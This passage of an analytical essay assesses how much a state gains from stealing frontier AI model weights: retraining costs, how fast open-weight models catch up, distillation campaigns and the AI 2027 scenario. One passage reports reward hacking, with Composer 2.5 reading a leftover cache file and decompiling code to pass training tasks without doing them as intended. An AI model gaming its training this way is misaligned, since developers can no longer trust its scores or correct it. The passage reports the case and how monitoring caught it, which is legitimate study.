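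A state without 230 chips could use low-rank adaptation, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added numbers. This takes only somewhat more memory than running the model. The method works well for narrow changes but less reliably for large ones.

Most of the work is preparing the examples. T-Tech collected 14 million instructions from public sources and kept 468,000 after removing duplicates, poor examples, and tasks that were too easy or too confusing. It then had larger Chinese models write eight answers to each remaining instruction, about 3.7 million in total for a single fine-tuning set, and used a scoring model to help pick the best.

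This recipe would be harder to apply to a stolen frontier model. T-Tech's model had 32 billion parameters and learned from DeepSeek-V3 and the largest version of Qwen, which has 235 billion. A state that had stolen the best model in the world would have no stronger model at home for it to learn from. The state could have the stolen model write many answers and keep the good ones for training, or buy answers from newer closed models if it could still get access to them.

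The best-known failure of fine-tuning is forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Developers guard against it by mixing in examples of the skills they want to keep. T-Tech's experiments suggested that about 10% of the fine-tuning examples should be in English to keep the Russian model good at English. A thief does not know everything the original developer taught the model, so it may not notice for some time that the model has lost some of it.

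Extra rounds of fine-tuning also bring diminishing returns. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5-32B. Most of the model's improvement in mathematics came in the first third of fine-tuning. After that, its scores on two competition exams settled at about 79% and 72%.

### Further pre-training

When a state wants to teach a model a large body of material, such as a language it knows poorly or several years of new science, it can continue the pre-training. The computation is about 6 × active parameters × tokens. With 100 billion active parameters and 5 trillion new tokens, that is

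6 × (100 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 operations.

A thousand chips, each performing 8 × 10^14 operations a second, perform 8 × 10^17 together, so the run would take 3.75 million seconds, or about 43 days. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, it would cost between $1.6 million and $3.1 million.

The speed in this example is optimistic for older chips. It is about 40% of an H200's theoretical maximum with eight-bit numbers, but about 80% of its maximum with the 16-bit numbers that many teams still use. Denain and Wu assume that Chinese companies get 15% to 35% of the 16-bit maximum out of their H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At that rate, the run would take 100 to 235 days. Cursor did its further pre-training in an eight-bit format on B300s, which are much faster, so a team with similar chips and skill could probably finish the run in 43 days.

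Either way, further training is well within reach of most governments and far cheaper than starting again. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on about 36 trillion tokens. Training the example model from scratch on that many would take about seven times as long as training it on the 5 trillion, and the state would also have to do all the experiments that come before such a run.

Finding 5 trillion good tokens may be harder than finding the chips. That is nearly 4 trillion English words, far more than any single country's archives contain. Most of the text would have to come from the web, where much of it repeats what the model has already learned, or be generated by AI models. A state that only wants to add its own laws, newspapers and scientific papers would run out of text long before reaching that total, so its training job would be correspondingly smaller.

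More text does not always help, either. T-Tech compared two mixtures of 40 billion tokens for its Russian model, one containing only instructions with answers and the other also including ordinary web pages, encyclopedia articles and code. On a Russian translation of a 2025 mathematics competition, the model trained on instructions alone scored 0.63 and the other 0.47. The team connects this with recent evidence that heavily pre-trained models are harder to adapt through further training. Frontier models are pre-trained more heavily than almost any others, so the problem may well be worse for a thief.

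Further pre-training can also make the model forget things it learned earlier. The usual remedy is to mix in some of the original training data. The state would not have that data, but public web text is a reasonable substitute for part of it. Further pre-training can also disrupt behaviour that the developer added in post-training, such as following instructions and using tools, so the state would probably have to redo some of that work. It would be in a better position if it had also stolen the version from before post-training.

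Further pre-training, if done well, also makes the reinforcement learning that follows more productive. Cursor tested this on a small Qwen model, which it trained on code for three different lengths of time and then put through identical reinforcement learning. Versions that had become better at predicting code gained more from the reinforcement learning. Sasha Rush of Cursor reports the same finding in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

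### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the most demanding of the four methods, and for the kind of work that agents do, probably the most valuable.

The team needs many tasks with reliable graders. For mathematics, it can compare an answer with the known solution. Programming takes more ingenuity. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes giving an agent a working program with a large set of tests and having it delete a feature. The model in training must then rewrite the feature, and the tests show whether it has succeeded. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. Intelligence analysis and diplomacy have no such tests, so a state would need experts or another model to judge the answers.

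It also needs somewhere to run the attempts. Cursor ran each programming task on its own small virtual computer and built a system that could manage hundreds of thousands of these computers in a single cluster and start more than 500 a second. It used chips in three regions of the world to train Composer 2.

The computation differs from that of pre-training because the model must generate all the attempts before it can learn from them. If the state has a million tasks and the model attempts each one eight times, using 50,000 tokens per attempt, it must generate 400 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, a thousand chips would need 4.6 days to generate those tokens and another 3.5 days to train the model on them. Generation takes a third as many operations as training, but it occupies the chips for longer because they spend much of the time waiting for data. A 25-fold increase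 in tasks, like Cursor's, would extend the total from eight days to nearly seven months.

Reinforcement learning also fails in more ways than the other methods do. The most notorious is reward hacking, in which the model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Composer 2.5 once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the details of a function that Cursor had deleted. Another time, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring software. A team that missed them would reward the cheating and so reinforce it. Composer 2 also picked up odd habits, such as writing its reasoning into code comments, and Cursor had to add rewards to discourage them.

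The software that generates the attempts and the software that trains the model on them may round numbers slightly differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, this can send a token to a different expert during training, so the model learns from a different calculation than the one that produced the attempt. Cursor dealt with this by recording which experts handled each token and using the same ones during training.

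The K2-Think results raise the question of whether a state would gain less from training a stolen model further if the model had already been heavily fine-tuned. Cheng and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning, with about 92,000 checkable problems, to the original Qwen and to a version they had already fine-tuned. The training raised the original's score on a competition exam by nearly 40%, but it raised the fine-tuned version's score by only 5%, and that score soon levelled off or even fell. The fine-tuned version still finished ahead because it had started so much higher. The researchers suspect that heavy fine-tuning makes a model less able to try new approaches.

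A thief would most likely get the finished version of a frontier model, which has already been through a great deal of post-training. If the pattern holds, a modest programme of reinforcement learning would improve it very little. I wouldn't be confident

 that it does, since the test used one small model and public problems, while the leading developers keep getting gains from far larger sets of harder tasks. But a state without such tasks is in much the same position as the K2-Think team.

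### What teams have built from other people's weights

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA was an early example of what outsiders do with a model they could not have trained. That March, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest version on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and hobbyists were soon fine-tuning it on single gaming cards. The results looked impressive in conversation, but later that year researchers at Berkeley found that models made this way copied ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy. The episode showed that fine-tuning takes little skill or money but adds little when the underlying model is weak.

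T-Tech went further with T-pro 2.0. It replaced 34,000 entries in Qwen's vocabulary so the model could read Russian in fewer tokens. It then trained the model on 40 billion tokens, which comes to about 8 × 10^21 operations. The thousand chips in the example could do that in under three hours. The model's score on MERA, a broad test of Russian, rose from 0.58 to 0.66. Its reasoning barely changed. It scored 0.54 on one set of Russian olympiad problems, against 0.53 for the original Qwen, and did slightly worse on some other tests.

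A more telling comparison is with GigaChat 2 Max, a leading Russian commercial model, which scored about the same as T-pro on MERA but only 0.14 on the olympiad problems. T-Tech ran the comparison itself, so the results may slightly favor T-pro. Even so, a modest amount of work on free Chinese weights seems to have produced a model that could compete with Russia's own, and nearly all of its reasoning ability came from Alibaba.

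K2-Think needed only public data and open-source training software. Cheng and colleagues report that in mathematics it matched or beat much larger open models, including DeepSeek v3.1. The full system also used other models to plan each solution and choose the best of three answers, so the new training does not account for all of its performance. The paper has about 30 authors, which gives a rough idea of the size of team a state would need for work at this level.

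Cursor's models are the most ambitious of these cases. Cursor made Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the training helped most with the kind of work it targeted. On Cursor's own test of programming work, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 36.0 for Kimi, 58.2 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The gains were smaller on public tests. On Terminal-Bench, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot had reported for Kimi, though Kimi scored only 65.1 when Cursor tested it.

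Two months later, Composer 2.5 matched Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on coding tests, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Cursor says that 85% of the model's compute went into additional training. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot. Assuming that Moonshot trained on 30 trillion tokens, Cursor's share would be about 3 × 10^25 operations, or ten times the figure in the worked example. With that much additional training, starting from another developer's weights saves only a small part of the total compute.

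Cursor also had help that a thief would not get. Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership, and that the American company Fireworks AI hosted the reinforcement learning and inference (quoted in Willison 2026). A state with stolen weights could not hire a specialist firm so openly, or ask the developer why something was not working. All of these teams except the LLaMA hobbyists also started from weights that came with a proper description and working software.

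A state therefore needs much more skill to make more ambitious changes to a model. A few engineers can connect a model to a search system or fine-tune it for a ministry. A good university group or a technology company can adapt it to a national language or improve its mathematics. Bringing a model from well behind the frontier to level with it, even in one field, took a company with its own low-level chip software, a huge system for running tasks and a lot of computing power. A state with all of that could do the same with an open-weight model, as Cursor did, and would have less need to steal a model.

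Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI business, using ten times as much compute. In June 2026 it announced a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters, pre-trained on over 100,000 GPUs, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026). SpaceX had just announced that it was buying the company for $60 billion. Political pressure may also be pushing Cursor to build its own models. A US House report named it among the American companies running Chinese models, and it may now drop them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. Two rounds of work on Kimi presumably taught Cursor's engineers a lot about training, but they could use that knowledge at this scale only because someone else supplied the chips.

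## How soon a stolen model loses its advantage

A stolen model stays the same unless the thief can retrain it, so how long it gives the thief an advantage depends on how fast other models improve.

### The pace of releases

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These are its scores for some of the leading closed models of 2026.

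| Release date | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 | 156 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 158 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 166 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the scores for Fable 5.1 and Argon in October, when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead on 169. Less than three weeks later, Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The scores have wide error margins, so differences of a point or two mean little. But a thief who took Opus 4.6 in February would have had one of the best models in the world, and by November that model would have been 19 points behind. For comparison, only 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months later.

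AISI has seen similar progress in hacking. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two newer models had broken into the much harder network described earlier.

### What to compare a stolen model with

An old stolen model is still useful to a state if it outperforms anything else the state could use, so comparing it with its developer's newest model can be misleading. The best alternative to theft varies by state.

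If a state can buy access to closed models, stealing a released one would give it privacy, freedom from safeguards and insurance against a cut-off, but not better answers. Without a stolen model, a state that has lost access would run the best open-weight model.

A state with its own AI companies might have access to even better models, because those companies may hold some they have not released. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quoted Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who thought it quite possible that Chinese companies privately had very good models. Another executive, Pukar Hamal of SecurityPal AI, replied in effect that China lacks the chips and data to compete at the frontier. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026. Outsiders cannot check these claims, and a state's leaders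 may know much more about their own companies' models than they say.

Any state with enough chips can run the best open-weight models. The open-weight lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, therefore limits how long a stolen model gives the thief an advantage. This assumes that companies keep publishing the weights of models as good as today's.

### Measurements of the open-weight lag

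In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the weights were published. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which had about the same score.

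On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka's figures for earlier releases range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, with Kimi K3 at 95.

Epoch AI's own estimates of the general lag are similar. It put the average at about three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026.

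For hacking, the lag seems to be longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had already reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

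In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched a model five months older than itself.

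The other test used the simulated network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. GLM-5.2 may have stalled because it lost track of what it was doing over a long task, rather than because it lacked hacking skill.

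The lag had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, and it had since shortened. But AISI warned that the newer result did not show whether open-weight models would keep up with the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Kimi K3 provided early evidence that July. The British and American governments' testing bodies found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

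In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks without human help. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch's scores are broadly in line with their account. GLM-5.3 was 5 points behind Mythos Preview and 11 behind the newest models.

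### Why the measurements differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of end date. Barry counted back from October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by mid-September at the latest. Counting back from the release date, as Raschka and AISI do, would have made the lag at least a month shorter. Raschka's two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 and 93 days, differ for the same reason. The shorter, release-date figure is more relevant to a thief because it measures how long a particular closed model stayed ahead.

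How far open-weight models lag also varies by skill. Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), so the model that set the three-month general lag may do little to shorten the lag in hacking. By contrast, CAISI, the American partner in the Kimi K3 test, judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall, which puts it six months behind, but similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking, which puts it only four months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

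Public tests probably understate how far open models trail the best closed ones, because developers can see the questions and train their models on similar ones, even without meaning to cheat. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, noted that Kimi K3 scored close to the best closed models on standard tests but was brittle in use. When Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks that the closed models did fairly well. If real work resembles those tasks more than it resembles public benchmarks, the three-month figure is too short.

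Once the best models get nearly everything right on an old test, followers catch up on the score even if they are still well behind on harder work. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore used a different set of tests for each period and scored every model relative to that period's best result. On that measure, DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

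The scores are also imprecise. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the margin of error ran from 148 to 159. Judging by that range alone, Kimi K2.6 could have been slightly worse than GPT-5, which was eight months old, or slightly better than GPT-5.5, which came out three days later.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag in months |
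|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 2 at release, 3 by December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

A reasonable low estimate of how long a stolen model keeps its advantage is three months, and a reasonable higher one is 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch's range for hacking. A state that needs a model for difficult, unusual work might do better to assume a longer period.

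### Calculating the useful life

A stolen model has an advantage from the day the thief gets it running until the day an open-weight model matches it. So

useful life = open-weight lag − the model's age at theft − set-up time.

A stolen model's age is measured from the developer's public release. Suppose a state steals a model one month after release and takes another month to get it running. The stolen model then stays ahead of open-weight models for one month if they lag by three months, or for 4.5 months if they lag by 6.5 months.

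If the state takes the model before release, the time left until release adds to the model's useful life. Assuming the shorter lag of three months, a model taken three months before release and running a month later stays ahead for 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 months.

| When the state steals the model | Months ahead, 3-month lag | Months ahead, 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| One month after release | 1 | 4.5 |
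| On the day of release | 2 | 5.5 |
| Three months before release | 5 | 8.5 |

These figures all assume that set-up takes one month, which may be optimistic for a model with an unusual architecture. Each extra month of set-up shortens the stolen model's useful life by a month. If the lag is three months, a thief who takes a month-old model and needs two months to get it running gains no capability.

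An average lag can also mislead, because strong open-weight models arrive at irregular intervals, so how long a stolen model stays ahead depends heavily on luck. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with both on 4 November. Fable 5 had stayed ahead for 148 days (unless another open-weight model matched it in between), and Fable 5.1 for only 64. A thief who took each model a month after its release and needed another month to run it would have had an advantage for 88 days with Fable 5 but only four with Fable 5.1, the better model.

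The stolen copy still works after an open-weight model matches it, but the state might well switch to the open-weight model, which is easier to maintain and whose origin it doesn't need to hide. The open-weight model may also be cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, a long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got much less far. These costs are estimates from the developers' advertised prices, so the saving could be quite different for a state using its own chips.

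Even one month could be enough for several hacking operations, but the 4.5-month lag is more relevant to a hacking unit because it comes from tests of hacking.

### Why unreleased models are worth more

Another reason to prefer an unreleased model, besides the head start, is that nobody can buy one. For a few months, the thief would have a better model than the developer's paying customers have and, in hacking, a better one than most defenders have.

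Mythos Preview is the clearest recent example. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Suppose a state had copied the model on the day of the announcement and got it running a month later. If GLM-5.3 really matched it in September, the state would have had a four-month lead over open-weight models. By Epoch's scores, it would still have had a small lead in October.

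Developers may also hold back their best models for longer than outsiders realise. Raschka measures the lag from public release, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But the gap between finishing a model and releasing it can be short. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to everyone else 13 days later. The calculation assumes three months, which might be too long in a year when companies are racing to release.

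An unreleased model may also be unfinished. If the thief copies it before post-training, it may be poor at following instructions and using tools, and the thief would have to do the post-training itself. A version from three months before release could be noticeably weaker than the released one, in which case an open-weight model would match it sooner than the formula predicts. The thief also has no published test results to show whether the model is worth running.

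### Distillation as a rival to theft

Followers may stay close to the leaders partly through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of closed ones. When a developer releases a better model, followers can switch to training on its answers, so their source of training material doesn't go out of date the way stolen weights do.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

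Generating 16 million answers is cheap compared with training a frontier model. Even if each answer were 5,000 tokens long, the full set would come to 80 billion tokens. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, twice the $10 price of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At the Opus price, the full set would cost $1.6 million.

The NSA, CISA and FBI took up the complaint in their September advisory. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the technique as an attack meant to reveal how a model reasons as well as what it answers. American AI companies gave the authorities similar warnings. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Martindale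 adds that developers may find direct campaigns fairly easy to stop, but that followers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to prevent.

How much distillation contributes to the short lag is disputed. The 16 million exchanges in the February figures are more than 30 times the 468,000 instructions that T-Tech selected for its Russian model, so they could matter a lot in post-training. But 80 billion tokens is less than 0.3% of the 30 trillion that a large model might read in pre-training, and the followers had to do the pre-training themselves. DeepSeek's share of the exchanges was smaller than T-Tech's set, so it probably doesn't explain much of DeepSeek's progress unless DeepSeek chose its exchanges extremely well or had other sources.

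Kimi K3's weakness at hacking fits the view that Moonshot relies on distillation. The Decoder also suggests this as a possible explanation in its headline. Closed models refuse to build attacks for ordinary customers, so a developer that trains on their answers gets few examples of that skill. AISI and CAISI switched off those safeguards for their comparison, so they saw abilities that Moonshot could not have seen.

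GLM-5.3 is harder to explain this way. Z.ai had no obvious access to Mythos Preview, but five months later it had a model that could build similar attacks. It could have learned something from GPT-5.5, on sale from April, but it would have met the safeguards there too. Z.ai's engineers probably worked much of it out themselves. Neither case settles the question, because a company can distil general programming skill and then add hacking skill through its own reinforcement learning.

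Distillation, unlike stealing weights, does not require a state to break into a company's most closely guarded systems, and it can continue for as long as the state can query the model. But the state needs a good model of its own to train and enough chips to train it, and the result will usually be weaker than the original. Stolen weights give a state with few chips a complete frontier model at once.

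The two methods also work well together. A state that runs a stolen model can generate as much training material for a new model as its chips allow, and the developer can't stop it by closing an account. The state can also see the probability the stolen model gives to every possible next token, and the new model learns more from these probabilities than from the chosen words alone.

If American companies manage to stop distillation, open-weight models may fall further behind, which would keep stolen weights useful for longer. If the lag grew from three months to six, the month-old model in the worked example would stay ahead for four months instead of one.

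### When an old model is good enough

Sella Nevo made two replies to the snapshot argument in 2024, and neither depends on the thief having the newest model.

Misuse does not require the newest model. If a stolen model can help someone do something terrible, it can still do so after the developer releases a better one. But the theft may add to the risk only for a short time, because an open-weight model may soon be able to help with the same thing.

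By October 2026, an open-weight model could do some kinds of hacking. Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each. A state that wants to do this doesn't need to steal a model. A stolen model is therefore most valuable for misuse from when it first makes a dangerous task possible until an open-weight model does the same.

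Defenders can shorten that period by using the newest closed models to find and fix software flaws, which leaves fewer for a stolen model to exploit even if no open-weight model has caught up. The organisations with access to Mythos Preview were doing this. Defenders can't do the same against weapons research, because they can't change the chemistry that a weapon relies on. A stolen model that gives useful help with a weapon will still give it in five years, so I expect Nevo's reply to be strongest for weapons research.

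In his other reply, Nevo accepted that obsolescence matters more in competition between countries, but thought that theft might still put a state years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That is plausible if the state would otherwise have to build a model from scratch with few chips and little experience, but much less plausible if it can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. On any of the measured lags, a stolen model is months ahead of the free alternative.

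An advantage lasting years would become realistic again if companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models. Moonshot has already held back part of what Kimi K3.1 Pro could do, and a government might one day ban such releases. A state with a stolen copy would then keep its advantage until someone else published an equally good model or sold it one. Theft looks more attractive to a state that expects open-weight releases to stop.

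### Stealing more than once

A state could also replace its ageing copy by stealing the next model. One successful theft suggests that another is possible, and a state that kept hidden access to a developer's systems might be able to take each new version before its release.

*AI 2027*, a fictional account of a race between the United States and China, has China steal a model called Agent-2 from the leading American company but not its successors, Agent-3 and Agent-4. The scenario's writers disagreed about how likely this was, and one later called the choice a toss-up. They thought the company and the US government could fairly cheaply make a second theft much harder and slower. Another theft would also have gained China little, because in the story it was only two or three months behind through 2027.

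An outside reader who commented on the scenario before publication expected China to succeed in stealing again. The reader thought China would get at least the results of later post-training, and probably the full weights, partly because future models might be smaller than the scenario assumes. But the reader noted that the company makes only three main models before its security becomes very good at the end of 2027. When each operation takes months and AI progresses that fast, a state has time for only a few operations.

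The story's figures suggest that slowing a thief down can be almost as good as stopping it. After the first theft, the company's new defences would make a similar attempt take more than three months. If open-weight models lag by three months, a thief who started on release day would finish copying the model at about the time an open-weight model matched it, so only a theft that began well before release would be worth the effort. With a 6.5-month lag, the thief would still have a couple of months of advantage after set-up.

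Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how uneven the benefit of repeated theft would be. Suppose a state had stolen every Fable model a month after release and had each one running a month later. Fable 5 would have been running from 8 August, Fable 5.1 from 31 October and Fable 5.2 from 8 January 2027. The state would have been ahead of open-weight models from August until 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would then have had no advantage for at least two months, until Fable 5.2 was running. The second theft would have given it an advantage for only four days, which it could not have predicted.

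## Using a stolen model to speed up domestic AI research

A stolen model stays ahead of the free alternatives for only a few months, but in that time it could help the thief build a successor. This is the best argument for theft, because a state that managed it would not need to steal again. Banerjee thinks a lagging country would find it far easier to leapfrog the leaders if it had a model that made research five times as fast.

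Whether that is realistic depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and whether a thief could get the same benefit as the developer.

### The work a model could take over

AI researchers think of a change to a model's design or training, write code to test it, train small models with and without it, and use the results to decide what to try next. A stolen model could help at every step.

A stolen model would most obviously help by writing code. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. But faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount. Suppose a project takes five days of coding and five days of other work. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 5.6 days instead of 10, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the pace would only double. A post by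 Kwa on the forum LessWrong, and the discussion under it, apply this reasoning to Anthropic. When other work limits the pace, faster coding lets people test more ideas, but they may find good ones about as often as before. Kwa works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and notes that colleagues there disagree with the assumptions.

Models have also become good at running experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had nearly solved the test. This skill would be particularly useful to a thief, who would want to reproduce leading developers' published methods before trying anything new.

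Choosing the next experiment is harder. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People's choices are easiest to improve on when they are struggling, so the score may overstate Claude's judgement in routine work.

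A stolen model could also produce practice problems, worked solutions and simulated workplaces for agents as training data for its successor. The new model could learn to imitate the stolen model's answers, but a model trained only by imitation will rarely become much better than the one it imitates. Using the stolen model to grade the new model's attempts in reinforcement learning is more promising, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

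A stolen model used as a grader may be biased, though. When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A successor trained on such scores might learn to write like the stolen model instead of producing better work.

### What the weights add to the answers

A state could get much of this help by renting access to a closed model, or by training its own model on a closed model's answers. But the leading American developers forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competitor, and they can see the research code that customers send. A state with its own copy avoids both problems.

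A state that has stolen a model's weights can also adapt the model to its own research. Its engineers could fine-tune the model on their internal code and past experiments, or train it to write software for domestic chips that a foreign provider has no reason to support. The state could even build a successor by training the stolen weights further, without repeating most of the original pre-training.

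Theft offers the greatest advantage when a developer's unreleased model is much better at research than anything on the market. A state can't rent or distil such a model, so theft is its only way to use it.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The most detailed version of this argument is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about a leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. *AI 2027* measures AI's help with a research-speed multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take. It covers only progress from better methods, which the scenario counts as about half of AI progress, with the other half coming from more computing power.

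In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's AI research by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026. *AI 2027* estimates that China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% if it stole the model. This assumes that the thief gets almost the full benefit that the developer does.

China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power at this stage and is six months behind. Its leaders suspect they will get only one chance to steal a model, so they have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's research. It is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at deciding what to study.

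In AI 2027, by August China is running Agent-2 and has trained it further, despite American retaliation. It is now two months behind instead of six. But its research moves at only half OpenBrain's pace, which AI 2027 attributes mainly to a shortage of computing power. China has 10% of the world's total, OpenBrain has 20%, and American companies together, including OpenBrain, have 70%. China's AI research multiplier is 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25. China has also lost its last spy in the company and must now train its own models, and AI 2027 expects the gap to grow.

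A multiplier of 10 is much higher than the 3 that Agent-2 gave OpenBrain at the start of the year. So although the stolen file gave China's researchers a better starting point, most of their speed by August must come from what they did after the theft, with the help of secrets from China's spies.

Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails. In the scenario, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but these aren't very useful to a country without a notable AI project of its own. Stolen weights would also be of little use to Russia as a research tool, because it does hardly any AI research for a model to make 50% faster. Russia could still use the weights for hacking.

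### The writers' revised dates

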